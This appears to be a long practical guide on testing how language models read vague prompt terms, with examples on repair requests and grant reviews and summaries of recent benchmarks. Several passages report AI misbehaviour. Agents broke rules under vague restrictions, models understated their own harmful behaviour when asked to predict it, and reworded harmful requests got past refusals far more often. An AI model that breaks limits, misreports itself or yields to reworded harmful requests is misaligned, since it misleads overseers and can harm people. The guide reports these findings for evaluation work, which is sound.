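The fuller prompts did not always help, and they did worse than the minimal ones at sorting a set of news articles by subject. Adding two worked examples for each possible answer gave the most consistent improvement. Pecher and colleagues tested only small models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They called a prompt "underspecified" when it lacked the instruction or the list of answers, and they did not test vague words. Their results support the general idea that a prompt which leaves more open gives less stable answers, but they do not measure how much defining "harmful" or "concise" would help.

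The models that Yang and colleagues tested are now old, so the size of the effect has probably changed. But developers' guides confirm that default behavior still differs between model versions.

### The cost of specifying everything

Unstated requirements are fragile, but stating them all in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

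Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim clashed with other formatting rules. But the models also did worse on requirements with no obvious conflict. Llama's success at mentioning transport options fell by 63.9%, and GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. The most likely explanation is that a model misses some instructions when it has many to follow.

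Prompt writers also state requirements that the model would meet anyway. Yang and colleagues took requirements from existing prompts and found that the models met 65.2% of them without being told. They then had a program search for the best set of requirements to state, using Llama 3.3 70B, which improved accuracy by 3.8% and made the prompts 41% to 45% shorter. Current models can probably follow longer lists than GPT-4o could, so 19 requirements may no longer be too many. But a long set of definitions takes work to write and maintain, and a model can keep to its earlier associations with a word despite a written definition.

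### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Stronger models handle unclear requests better in several ways. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) claims that Opus 4.7 handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. Tests from late 2026 support some improvement, but even the strongest models still perform much worse when a request leaves out details.

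In *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models control simulated devices in homes, cars and phones. They wrote 314 tasks in eight styles and measured how often each model completed a task. The table shows results for GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna on four of the styles.

| Style | Example | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
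| Template | "For Bedroom Lamp 1, set brightness to 20%." | 81.2% | 65.0% |
| Direct | "Set the bedroom lamp's brightness to 20%." | 81.5% | 72.0% |
| Colloquial | "Turn that bedroom light down to 20%, will ya?" | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| Implicit | "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer." | 44.9% | 31.2% |

The success rate of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, fell by 36.3 percentage points from the template style to the implicit style. The success rates of the three weaker GPT-5.6 models fell by a similar amount, 34 to 38 points, but Astra started higher and lost a smaller share of its successes.

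The models understood the requests better than the drop suggests. The grading still required the original details, and no reader could tell from "a little dimmer" that the user wanted exactly 20%. The agents dealt only with the simulated devices, so they apparently could not ask the user. GPT-6 Astra also got many details right in tasks that it failed overall, and its accuracy on individual device settings fell less, by 22.8 points. The result does show that greater ability cannot replace information that only the user has. The colloquial style is a fairer test of reading because it keeps the 20%, and GPT-6 Astra lost about ten points in that style.

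A stronger model can also read a request in a way its user does not want. One type of task in the same benchmark asked for a list of devices that met some condition, which sometimes required looking up another value first. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 4.3% of these tasks, compared with 85.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Terra. In 129 of Astra's 132 failed attempts, it gave the correct list but added the value it had looked up, as if the user had asked for that too.

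Other benchmarks suggest a moderate gap between strong and weak models. *EverydayBench* (2026) graded agents on everyday digital work and counted the faults that came from failing to recognise what the user needed. Frontier models had 16.5 such faults for every 100 graded components, and low-cost models had 22.3. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception among the low-cost models, failing to look into a user's need about as rarely as the much larger Claude Fable 5.1.

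Recognising that a request is unclear seems to be a separate skill from carrying out a clear one. *NFTBench* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks involving NFTs, which are records of ownership for digital items. Twelve completed more than 70% of the artificial tasks they could carry out as written, but ten solved at most 30% of those that needed clarification. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each completed 194 of the 213 tasks overall, but Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 of the 13 that needed clarification and DeepSeek on six. The overall count doesn't show this difference, though 13 tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

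A model can do well on one kind of unstated intention and badly on another. Claude Opus 5.5 was good at noticing unclear requests in *NFTBench* but poor at finding unstated problems in *EnigmaForge* (2026), which gave models stories containing a problem that they had to notice and act on. When the story did not state the question, Opus 5.5 succeeded only 22.0% of the time, even though it was second best at recovering the story's facts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time, which matched its overall result. A model's overall ranking is a poor guide to how it will read a particular prompt, and neither benchmark tests how a model reads a word like "harmful" or "DEI".

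## Choosing which terms to check

Almost every sentence of a prompt contains a word that two people could read differently, so nobody can check them all. How much checking makes sense depends mostly on how many answers people will use without reading them closely. Somebody who asks for one summary can read it, see that it is too long and ask for a shorter one, which is quicker than testing how the model reads "concise". A prompt like Fox's, which will run on thousands of cases, needs the full sequence of checks because nobody will read most of the answers. For a prompt that a team uses a few times a week, testing the riskiest term on a few examples is probably enough.

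### Marking and grading the terms

The author first marks every word or phrase on which two competent readers could act differently. Readers who merely define a word differently don't matter if they would produce much the same output. For each marked term, the author then asks:

1. How far apart are the plausible readings?
2. How often would they lead to different outputs?
3. What would a wrong reading cost, and would anyone notice it?

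Rough answers are enough, but the second question requires real cases. Going through 20 or 30 and counting how many have different results under different readings is much better than guessing.

Suppose a housing association receives 2,000 repair requests a month and writes this system prompt for a model that will process them:

> Mark each repair request as urgent or routine. Write a concise summary for the repair team and mention any recent repairs at the address. Send the tenant a friendly reply that avoids jargon and does not promise a date.

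The author marks six terms and, after reading some old requests, fills in a table:

| Term | Two plausible readings | Requests affected per month | Cost of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "urgent" | Dangerous faults only, or anything that is hard to live with | 300 | A dangerous fault waits, or emergency plumbers visit minor ones |
| "concise" | The fault only, or also access times and what the tenant has tried | 1,500 | A repairer brings the wrong part or finds nobody at home |
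| "recent" | The past month, or the past two years | 200 | The team overlooks a fault that keeps returning |
| "friendly" | Chatty, or simply polite | 2,000 | A few tenants find the reply odd |
| "jargon" | Specialist terms only, or any trade word | 100 | A tenant has to look up a word |
| "promise a date" | Only "We will come on Tuesday", or also "We should be there this week" | 500 | Tenants wait at home for a visit that doesn't happen |

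"Friendly" and "jargon" can stay as they are. "Recent" and "promise a date" could cause real trouble, but the author can replace them with "in the past 12 months" and "does not say when the repair will happen", which leave much less to test. The two terms worth testing are "urgent" and "concise", which are harder to replace because each depends on several things at once.

The author was right to deal with "promise a date", even though it affects fewer requests than "friendly". The phrase restricts what the model may do, and a model that misreads a restriction often finishes the task with no sign of a problem. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks with either complete instructions or instructions that left one kind of information vague or missing. With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of tasks. With a vague goal, they finished only 25.9%,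 which a user would notice. With a vague restriction, they still finished 72.3%, but broke a rule in more than half of all runs.

Some of the restrictions were close to traps. In one task, the vague version prohibited material that was clearly secret but described tools for opening off-limits profiles as resources for the job. An ordinary vague restriction may do less harm, but Huang and colleagues' advice to users is still sensible. They recommend stating what the model may do and which data it may use before stating the result it should produce.

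### Finding terms the author has missed

Authors easily miss terms that need checking because they already know what they meant. The simplest remedy is to give the prompt to two or three colleagues and ask each separately what they would do with the same few cases. They should avoid the prompt's own words, since "I would mark the urgent ones as urgent" doesn't show what they think "urgent" means. With the housing prompt, one colleague might look up earlier repairs to the tenant's flat and another might look up repairs to the whole building. The author hadn't marked "the address" as a term to check, but can now change it to "the flat".

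The prompt's author can also ask the model for up to five readings of each instruction, with a case where those readings would lead to different outputs. The list will probably miss some readings and include others that nobody would intend.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) measured both problems. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to state each interpretation it found with the matching answer. For the request "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should give one database query that applies the budget to both kinds of film and another that applies it only to thrillers.

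The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and receives a higher reward for better ones. For an ambiguous question, the reward was the share of known valid answers that the model covered. For a clear question, each extra answer lowered the reward. The training therefore required examples with several valid answers, but not written-out interpretations. The table shows how often each model covered all the valid answers to an ambiguous question.

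| Model | Questions about a passage | Database requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, only prompted to list interpretations | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, only prompted | 45.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B after training | 61.0% | 74.1% |

Reviewers judged that about 90% of a sample of the trained model's interpretations fitted the answers paired with them. But the model also found ambiguity where there was none. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of its answers matched the correct one.

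Current frontier models can probably list interpretations better than these models could with prompting alone. Listing the readings of a word like "urgent" is still harder than answering the test questions, which had only two or three known answers on average, because nobody has a complete list of what "urgent" could mean. A model's list can help the author discover readings, but a short list doesn't show that a term is safe.

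It also helps to ask specifically how much each term covers. Su and Cardie found that models identified unclear scope as the cause of ambiguity much less often than people did. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope because the answer could be a continent or a single battle. Most of the models also too often labeled clear questions as ambiguous.

### Looking where models disagree

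The third way to find missed terms is to run the prompt on several models. *CLAIM* (2026) describes the idea that different models tend to give answers with the same meaning when a request is clear, and often give answers with different meanings when it is not. The prompt's author can run it on about a hundred real cases, using models from at least three companies, and read the cases where the models disagree.

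He, Zhou and colleagues (*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, 2026) used disagreement between language models to improve a codebook, a document that defines the categories annotators apply to texts, with rules and examples. Their codebook had 29 labels for what a mathematics tutor does in a lesson, such as different ways of helping a student. Two education experts had written a first version and revised it over six months. The researchers went back to the first version and had six models, each from a different company, use it to label 6,595 remarks by tutors.

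They measured the disagreement on each remark as D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n, where n is the number of models and p is the share of them that chose a given label. D is 0 when all six models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. A split of five to one gives 0.25 and a split of three to three gives 0.39. For a term with only two possible answers, such as "urgent" or "routine", D rises as the split gets more even, up to 0.39 with six models, so the author can skip the formula and start with the most even splits.

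The researchers then tried three ways for the experts to help with the disputed remarks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the revisions each time. The researchers scored each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks and comparing the models' combined labels with those the experts had agreed on.

| How the codebook was revised | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version, no revision | 53.4% | None |
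| The model revised it alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 52.0% to 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered the model's questions about disputed cases | 55.2% to 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts revised it themselves over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours for the whole project |

The disagreements helped locate the unclear parts of the codebook, but a model revising it alone could only guess what the experts wanted. Accuracy rose substantially only when the experts decided the disputed points themselves. For a prompt writer, this means labelling the disputed cases personally and writing down a reason for each, instead of approving a model's draft definition.

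The comparison with the six-month version is less impressive than it looks, because the experts did the three-hour tasks after the six months of work and already knew the material very well. The study also covered only one project and two experts. It is good evidence that disputed cases are worth an expert's time, but not that three hours can replace months of learning.

Agreement between models doesn't show that a term is safe to leave undefined, because the models can all misread it in the same way, or the sample may contain no borderline cases. Even for the ten labels with the least disagreement, the first codebook had a weighted F1 score of only 0.66, where 1 would mean that the models' labels matched the experts' perfectly. He and colleagues found much more variety between models from different companies than between models from the same company, so three versions of Claude would be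 a poor choice for this check.

Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the term. One model may be weaker than the others, or the case may lack a fact that all of them need. The author has to read the disputed cases to find out whether the term caused the disagreement.

### When a model will ask or hold back

Much of this work would be unnecessary if models asked about the terms that mattered. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) sets a standard close to the three questions above. Answering a clarifying question takes the user time and effort, so a model should ask only when the answer would change its decision. Current models don't reliably meet this standard.

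Agents ask for clarification most often when the gap in a prompt is obvious. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 13.2% when it was vague and 5.8% when a restriction was vague. A missing goal is hard to overlook, but an agent can act on one reading of a vague restriction without noticing that another is possible.

Newer models are better at holding back when an instruction is plainly vague. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had models choose puzzle pieces from people's instructions. The researchers rewrote each instruction at several levels of detail, from one that gave the piece's number, colour and pattern down to "Place the next piece." With each step towards vagueness, GPT-4.1 placed a piece about 9 percentage points less often, compared with 23 to 24 points for the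 newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The researchers also kept an instruction the same and added pieces that looked like the right one. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but the models held back hardly any more than before. They reacted much more to vague wording than to similar options. "Urgent" may cause difficulty of the second kind, because the word looks clear until a request arrives about a broken shower in a home with a newborn baby. If so, models are least likely to hold back on terms like this, which prompt writers easily miss.

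A model can also hold back without asking a clarifying question. When the models saw pictures of the pieces, GPT-5 asked one on 16.7% of turns, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.5, the newest model, and 3.5% for GPT-4.1.

Telling a model to ask questions can help a great deal if somebody is there to answer. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine frontier models incomplete software requests, based on 100 real freelance jobs, and told them to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test on 6% of the tasks when it could not ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine after asking, at 67%.

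The instructions in that test named details to ask about, such as the software's inputs and outputs. A general instruction to ask questions may work less well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Training models for this task can help them judge when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of underspecified instructions and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time.

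Models don't always make good use of the reply, either. *FinInteract* (2026) tested twelve models on ambiguous financial questions. GPT-5 asked about the right kind of ambiguity 86% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 94% of the time, but only two of the twelve models were more accurate when they could ask.

If a model acts without asking, a specific account of what it did makes its mistakes easier to catch. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded puzzle moves, with the board hidden from most of them. People accepted 78% of the wrong moves when they read the model's usual message, and 57% when the message also described the chosen piece. Adding a note of doubt whenever the model's own estimates were uncertain worked less well, because people accepted fewer correct moves (60%, down from 79%) as well as fewer wrong ones (50%).

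The housing association's model processes requests overnight, when nobody is available to clarify the prompt. The author can have it give a short reason for each "urgent" or "routine" label and add a third option that sends doubtful requests to a member of staff. A model that confidently misreads "urgent" won't use that option, so the author still needs to test the term.

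## Asking the model to define the term

The easiest way to find out how a model reads "urgent" or "DEI" is to ask it. This takes a few minutes, and the answer often includes a reading that the prompt's author had not thought of. However, the answer is only weak evidence of what the model will do.

### How to ask

The prompt's author should ask the model and version that will do the real task, with the same system prompt and settings. Another model's answer is a poor substitute. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful request. For only five categories did all four give the same type of rule, such as "always refuse" or "refuse unless certain conditions hold".

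If the real prompt limits the length of replies, the model may keep its definition within that limit, which was 120 characters in Fox's prompt. The author can add that the limit doesn't apply to this question.

Each question needs a fresh conversation, so that the model doesn't repeat its earlier answers. The wording shouldn't reveal the answer the author hopes for, because a question like "Surely DEI doesn't include Roman history?" encourages the model to agree. It also helps if the author writes down their own answers before seeing the model's, which could influence them.

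The author should then repeat the question, ideally about ten times. If the model gives a certain reading in a fifth of its answers, that reading will be absent from all five of five answers about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and from all ten of ten answers about a tenth of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Asking the model only for a definition is not enough, because the definition may fit more than one reading of the term. In the humanities grants case, "efforts to promote diversity, equity and inclusion" fits all three readings of "DEI". The prompt's author should also ask the model to say what the term includes and excludes, to give three borderline cases with a verdict on each, and to offer rival definitions.

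Mittal similarly asked what the model does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, and whether a fictional or professional setting changes its answer. Mittal then asked for the whole policy in one sentence. A prompt's author could usefully adapt the question about setting, for example by asking whether the verdict on a grant would change if the summary contained the word "inclusive". Mittal kept only the longest of three answers for each category, but a prompt's author should keep them all, because the differences between them are part of the result.

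### Sample questions for "DEI" and "concise"

For a prompt like Fox's, the author could write:

> I plan to send you summaries of humanities grants, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Before I do, please answer the following:
>
> 1. In one or two sentences, what would you take "DEI" to mean in that question?
> 2. What kinds of project would count, and which would not?
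> 3. Describe three projects that would be hard to decide, with your verdict on each and the reason.
> 4. What other definitions of "DEI" do people use, and which of your three verdicts would each one change?

The question quotes the real prompt exactly because "relate at all to DEI" and "promote DEI" could get different answers. Its last part asks the model what verdict each rival definition would lead to, which shows the prompt's author whether the choice of definition matters.

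"Concise" is a style term in the housing association's prompt, so its borderline cases have to be pieces of text:

> I will ask you to write "a concise summary for the repair team" of each tenant's repair request.
>
> 1. What would make a summary concise, and what would make it too long or too short?
> 2. Which details would you always keep, and which would you leave out?
> 3. Here is a real request: [text]. Write three summaries of it that are borderline concise. Say whether each one counts as concise, and why.
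> 4. How else might a reader understand "concise" here, and how would the summary change?

If the model lists the times when the tenant is at home among the details to leave out, the author has found a problem before a repairer makes a wasted trip.

### Reading the answers

Suppose a user asks the "DEI" question ten times, and every definition describes efforts to widen opportunity for under-represented groups. One answer gives a documentary about a racist massacre as a hard case. The hard cases differ between answers, so the user can't compare the verdicts directly. The user therefore asks about this documentary in ten new conversations, and the model classifies it as DEI in six and as not DEI in four.

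The definition was the same throughout, but it didn't specify whether a project's subject is enough to make it DEI. Fox and McDonald disagreed about the same thing. The author now knows that the prompt has to specify whether the subject is enough.

Other patterns call for different responses:

| Pattern in the answers | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same definition and verdicts each time, matching the author's | The model may share the author's reading | Test it on real cases |
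| Same definition and verdicts each time, but not the author's | The model has a different reading | Write the intended meaning into the prompt |
| Same definition, changing verdicts | The meaning is settled but its boundary isn't | Decide the borderline cases |
| Changing definitions | The model moves between meanings | Choose one meaning |
| Several definitions and no choice between them | The prompt doesn't favour any of them, but the model will still have to apply one | Choose one meaning |
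| A verdict that contradicts the definition | The definition is a poor guide to the model's decisions | Rely on the verdicts |

If the model's answers change, that is good evidence that it has no settled reading of the term. But consistent answers are much weaker evidence that its reading is right, as Wu and Xiao (2026) found in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, a study of words that a document defines in its own way. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names on an attached list. GPT-5.6 Terra received a clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks without the definition, and it answered wrongly when asked about a similar name that was not on the list.

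In Wu and Xiao's main test, DeepSeek V4 Flash incorrectly answered 229 of 761 multiple-choice questions about the vocabulary of an invented trading desk and restaurant group when it wasn't given the definitions. When they asked those 229 questions ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer every time on 93 of them.

When the source had given a common word a new meaning, disagreement between the repeated answers barely helped to detect wrong ones. Given a wrong answer and a right one, this measure identified the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's stated confidence did slightly worse than guessing. A prompt's author who uses "urgent" in an unusual sense could therefore get ten identical, confident and wrong definitions, and would notice the error only by reading them.

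Wu and Xiao also tried giving the model its own explanation of each term, written without the source. Accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but caused 79 new ones. With the source's definition, accuracy was 96.6%. A model drafted the questions and answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of definition is very large. Pasting the model's own definition into a prompt is a poor fix unless the prompt's author corrects it first.

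### Stating a rule without applying it

The main weakness of asking for a definition is that a model can define a term correctly and still fail to apply it. The best-known evidence comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), named after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

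The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had correctly defined.

| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 27% |
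| Generating | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku with a missing part | 0.40 | 40% |

These rates cover only concepts that the model defined correctly, so they measure failures that you would miss by checking only the definition. For the classifying rate, the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing, which is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, would score 1. A classifying rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are not doubled.

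A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. This criticism is fair for the classification rate, but the post also halves the other two rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues say they did not scale.

The post's better objection is that the study had no human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The post's author still expects that people would fail less often than the models did. The study can't show that only models have this gap between defining a term and applying it, but someone writing a prompt only needs to know that models have it.

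Some failures at generating may have had little to do with the concept, because the tasks added conditions about theme, form and vocabulary, which a model can understand but carry out badly. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task in which Claude 4.7 Opus had to write a text whose word counts formed a palindrome. The model understood the pattern but miscounted by one word in two of the three pairs. Likewise, a model that defines "concise" as "under 40 words" and then writes 43 may have miscounted. Classifying is a cleaner test of whether a model understands a concept, and it is the task closest to sorting items with a term like "DEI".

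The models in the Potemkin study are now old, but tests on newer ones have found similar contradictions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model produced something that depended on a concept, then judged it in a separate request. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example they had written, but 0.60 when they judged a list of examples.

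They also found that the more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed. This correlation across ten models in one field doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a warning that a model can faithfully apply a wrong definition.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the Potemkin design to puzzles in which a hidden rule changes one coloured grid into another. Besides producing the correct grid, the models had to write the rule as a computer program, judge examples, make new ones, repair faulty ones and work backwards from a result. The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of the standard puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%.

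Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the model's program was correct, and found that models still frequently contradicted it. A program can't be vague the way a definition can, so this is better evidence that models contradict themselves than the drop in the overall score. Newer models may do so less.

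### Terms without a correct definition

An ABAB rhyme scheme and a Nash equilibrium each have a correct definition, but "DEI" has none that everybody accepts. Nobody could calculate a Potemkin rate for "DEI" because there would be no agreed way to select the correct definitions or mark the later answers.

The prompt's author can still compare the model's definition with their own and with the model's verdicts. A model could pass both checks and be useful to Fox but not to McDonald.

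When a term is contested, it is also harder to show that a model's verdict contradicts its definition. Anyone can check whether two lines rhyme. But if a model defines DEI as "efforts to advance equity" and then says that a history of a massacre counts, somebody could argue that teaching this history does advance equity, because "equity" is as disputed as "DEI". The model's verdicts on borderline cases are therefore usually more informative than its definition.

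Models may also treat a contested term cautiously and describe what supporters and critics each mean by it. That is a good answer to a question about politics, but it doesn't show which meaning the model will use when it has to answer "Yes" or "No". The Potemkin rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would depart from its definition of "DEI", and the actual rate could be higher or lower.

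### Whether models can report their own rules

The gap between how a model defines a term and how it applies it would matter less if models could reliably describe how they decide. There is evidence that they sometimes can. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reported that models could describe how much weight they had learned to give different factors in a decision, and that training made these descriptions more accurate.

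In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated and extended this work. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences. One character, for example, chose between washing machines by weighing noise, price and three other features. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on the characters' choices without stating the preferences, and then asked it in separate conversations how much each feature mattered.

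The model learned to follow the intended preferences before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, the preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The preferences it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After more training, the figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reporting preferences. Smaller versions also learned to choose well, but they never became good at describing the preferences.

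Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored in a layer (a stage of the model's processing) early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. When they restricted training to roughly the first quarter to half of a smaller model's layers, its reports became much more accurate. Someone writing a prompt can't see where a model stores its interpretation of "urgent".

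Before this training, the reports from all but the smallest model were also better than chance. The researchers think that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. If so, a model's definition is a better guide to its ordinary uses of a word than to the odd ones that most need finding, such as Llama 3's link between "enthusiastic" and dishonesty.

The results are worse outside such controlled experiments. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation (0.04) with their measured behaviour. The frontier models' predictions were not detectably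 better than those of the smaller models.

Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the correlation was about the same (0.28) when the models were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' answers described AI assistants in general and contained little information specific to each model. The models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

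This study measured how often models do things, not how they interpret words, so it applies only indirectly to definitions. It does support asking about specific cases, since predictions improved when the models saw the actual questions. For a term like "harmful" or "biased", the prompt writer could also ask how "an AI model given this prompt" would apply it, which may avoid some of the flattering answers.

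Mittal's study is closer to a test of stated definitions, because it compared the rules each model stated with its responses to harmful requests. The responses matched the rules 25% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B, 29% for DeepSeek V3.1, 55% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for o4-mini, a model that reasons before replying. But for 13 of the 45 categories, o4-mini didn't give a rule clear enough to test, and these models are old too.

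Wording accounted for much of the mismatch. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful requests but only 23% of the reworded versions. A model may therefore follow its definition on typical examples but depart from it on ones that look unfamiliar, so checking only typical examples would miss the problem.

Training can reduce the gap between the rules a model states and how it behaves. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models either to state rules that better predicted their behaviour or to follow their stated rules more closely, and both approaches worked. This helps developers, but someone who only writes prompts can't train the model.

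Researchers also disagree about whether models produce accurate reports by introspection, meaning by examining their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined some experiments that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In several, a simple program that saw only the input did as well as the model, so the model may not have needed introspection. The prompt's author doesn't have to settle this debate, because a definition that predicts the model's verdicts is useful whether or not it came from introspection.

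### People also misdescribe their rules

People, too, may know what they considered and still be wrong about why they made a decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and then had to explain their choice. The experimenters secretly switched the photographs, and many people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

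People can also apply a rule that they describe only loosely. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which people learned from examples which objects were "wudsy", an invented word. The experimenters reported that people's descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be using.

The author's own definition therefore needs testing too. An author who defines "urgent" as "dangerous" may still want to send a plumber the same day to a home with a newborn and no hot water. If the model follows the stated definition and marks that request as routine, the error is in the author's definition.

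Both definitions are best treated as hypotheses about how the model will classify particular cases. If a model says that a project counts as DEI only when it aims to widen opportunity, it should answer "No" for an edition of Roman laws and for the Colfax documentary. The author can test this by running each project's description through the real prompt several times.

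## Testing a yes-or-no term on labelled examples

Running two or three descriptions through the real prompt can show that a model doesn't follow its own definition. To find out how often the model departs from what the user means, and in which direction, the user needs a few dozen cases with the right answers already written down.

Suppose a foundation wants to know which of its 2,000 past humanities grants were DEI projects. Ruth, who runs the review, counts a project as DEI only if it aims to broaden the range of people who study, teach or take part in the humanities. She doesn't count a history of a minority group unless it also has that aim. In her prompt, she gives the model a project description and asks, "Is this a DEI project? Answer Yes or No," without including her definition.

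### Choosing the examples

Ruth collects 60 descriptions of four kinds:

| Kind | Number | Example | Ruth's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear positive | 15 | Fellowships to bring more first-generation students into archaeology | Yes |
| Clear negative | 15 | An edition of a medieval treatise on tides | No |
| Borderline case | 20 | A documentary about a strike by Mexican American miners | No |
| Minimal pair | 10 (five pairs) | Steelworkers' letters, put online "for researchers" or "for the research community" | No for both |

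The clear cases catch faults unrelated to the meaning of "DEI". If the model answers "Yes" for the treatise on tides, something else may be wrong, such as a description that never reached the model. Ruth needs clear cases of both kinds because a model that always answers "Yes" would get every clear positive right.

The borderline cases show where the model stops applying the term. Ruth can take them from the hard cases the model described when she asked for its definition, from grants on which several models disagreed, and from old arguments with colleagues. Real descriptions are better than invented ones, which tend to state a project's purpose more plainly than applicants do.

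A minimal pair is two examples that differ in only one feature. The two examples about the steelworkers' letters describe the same project, but one adds the word "community". If the model's answer changes from "No" to "Yes", that word is probably the reason. Another pair changes "steelworkers" to "Black steelworkers", which tests whether the subject affects the answer. A third changes "train graduate students" to "train graduate students from tribal colleges". Ruth labels these two examples differently, so a model that gives both the same answer has missed a distinction she cares about.

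When writing a pair of examples that should differ in one way, it's easy to change two things by accident. "An archive of steelworkers' letters" and "a community archive of steelworkers' letters" make a poor pair, because the added word may also imply that local people run the archive. The two veterans' projects in the real grant review also differed in more than one way.

### Labelling before running the prompt

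Ruth labels all 60 descriptions before she sees any of the model's answers. A language model nearly always gives a fluent reason for its answer to a borderline case. If Ruth read that reason first, it might persuade her to choose the same label, and the test would then overstate how closely her reading of the term matches the model's.

For each description she writes "Yes" or "No", a short reason, and whether she is sure. The model's answers may later change her mind about some labels, which is useful because it means her definition was incomplete. But she should keep the original label and record the new one beside it. Otherwise she won't know how much of a high score came from changing the labels.

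A second person should label the same descriptions. Ruth gives her colleague Dan her definition but not her labels. Where their labels differ, one of them may have misread the description, or the definition may not settle the case. People often disagree about labels like these more than they expect. It makes little sense to count the model's answer as wrong when two people with the same definition disagree about it. Ruth and Dan can agree on a label and add a line to the definition, or leave the case out of the error count.

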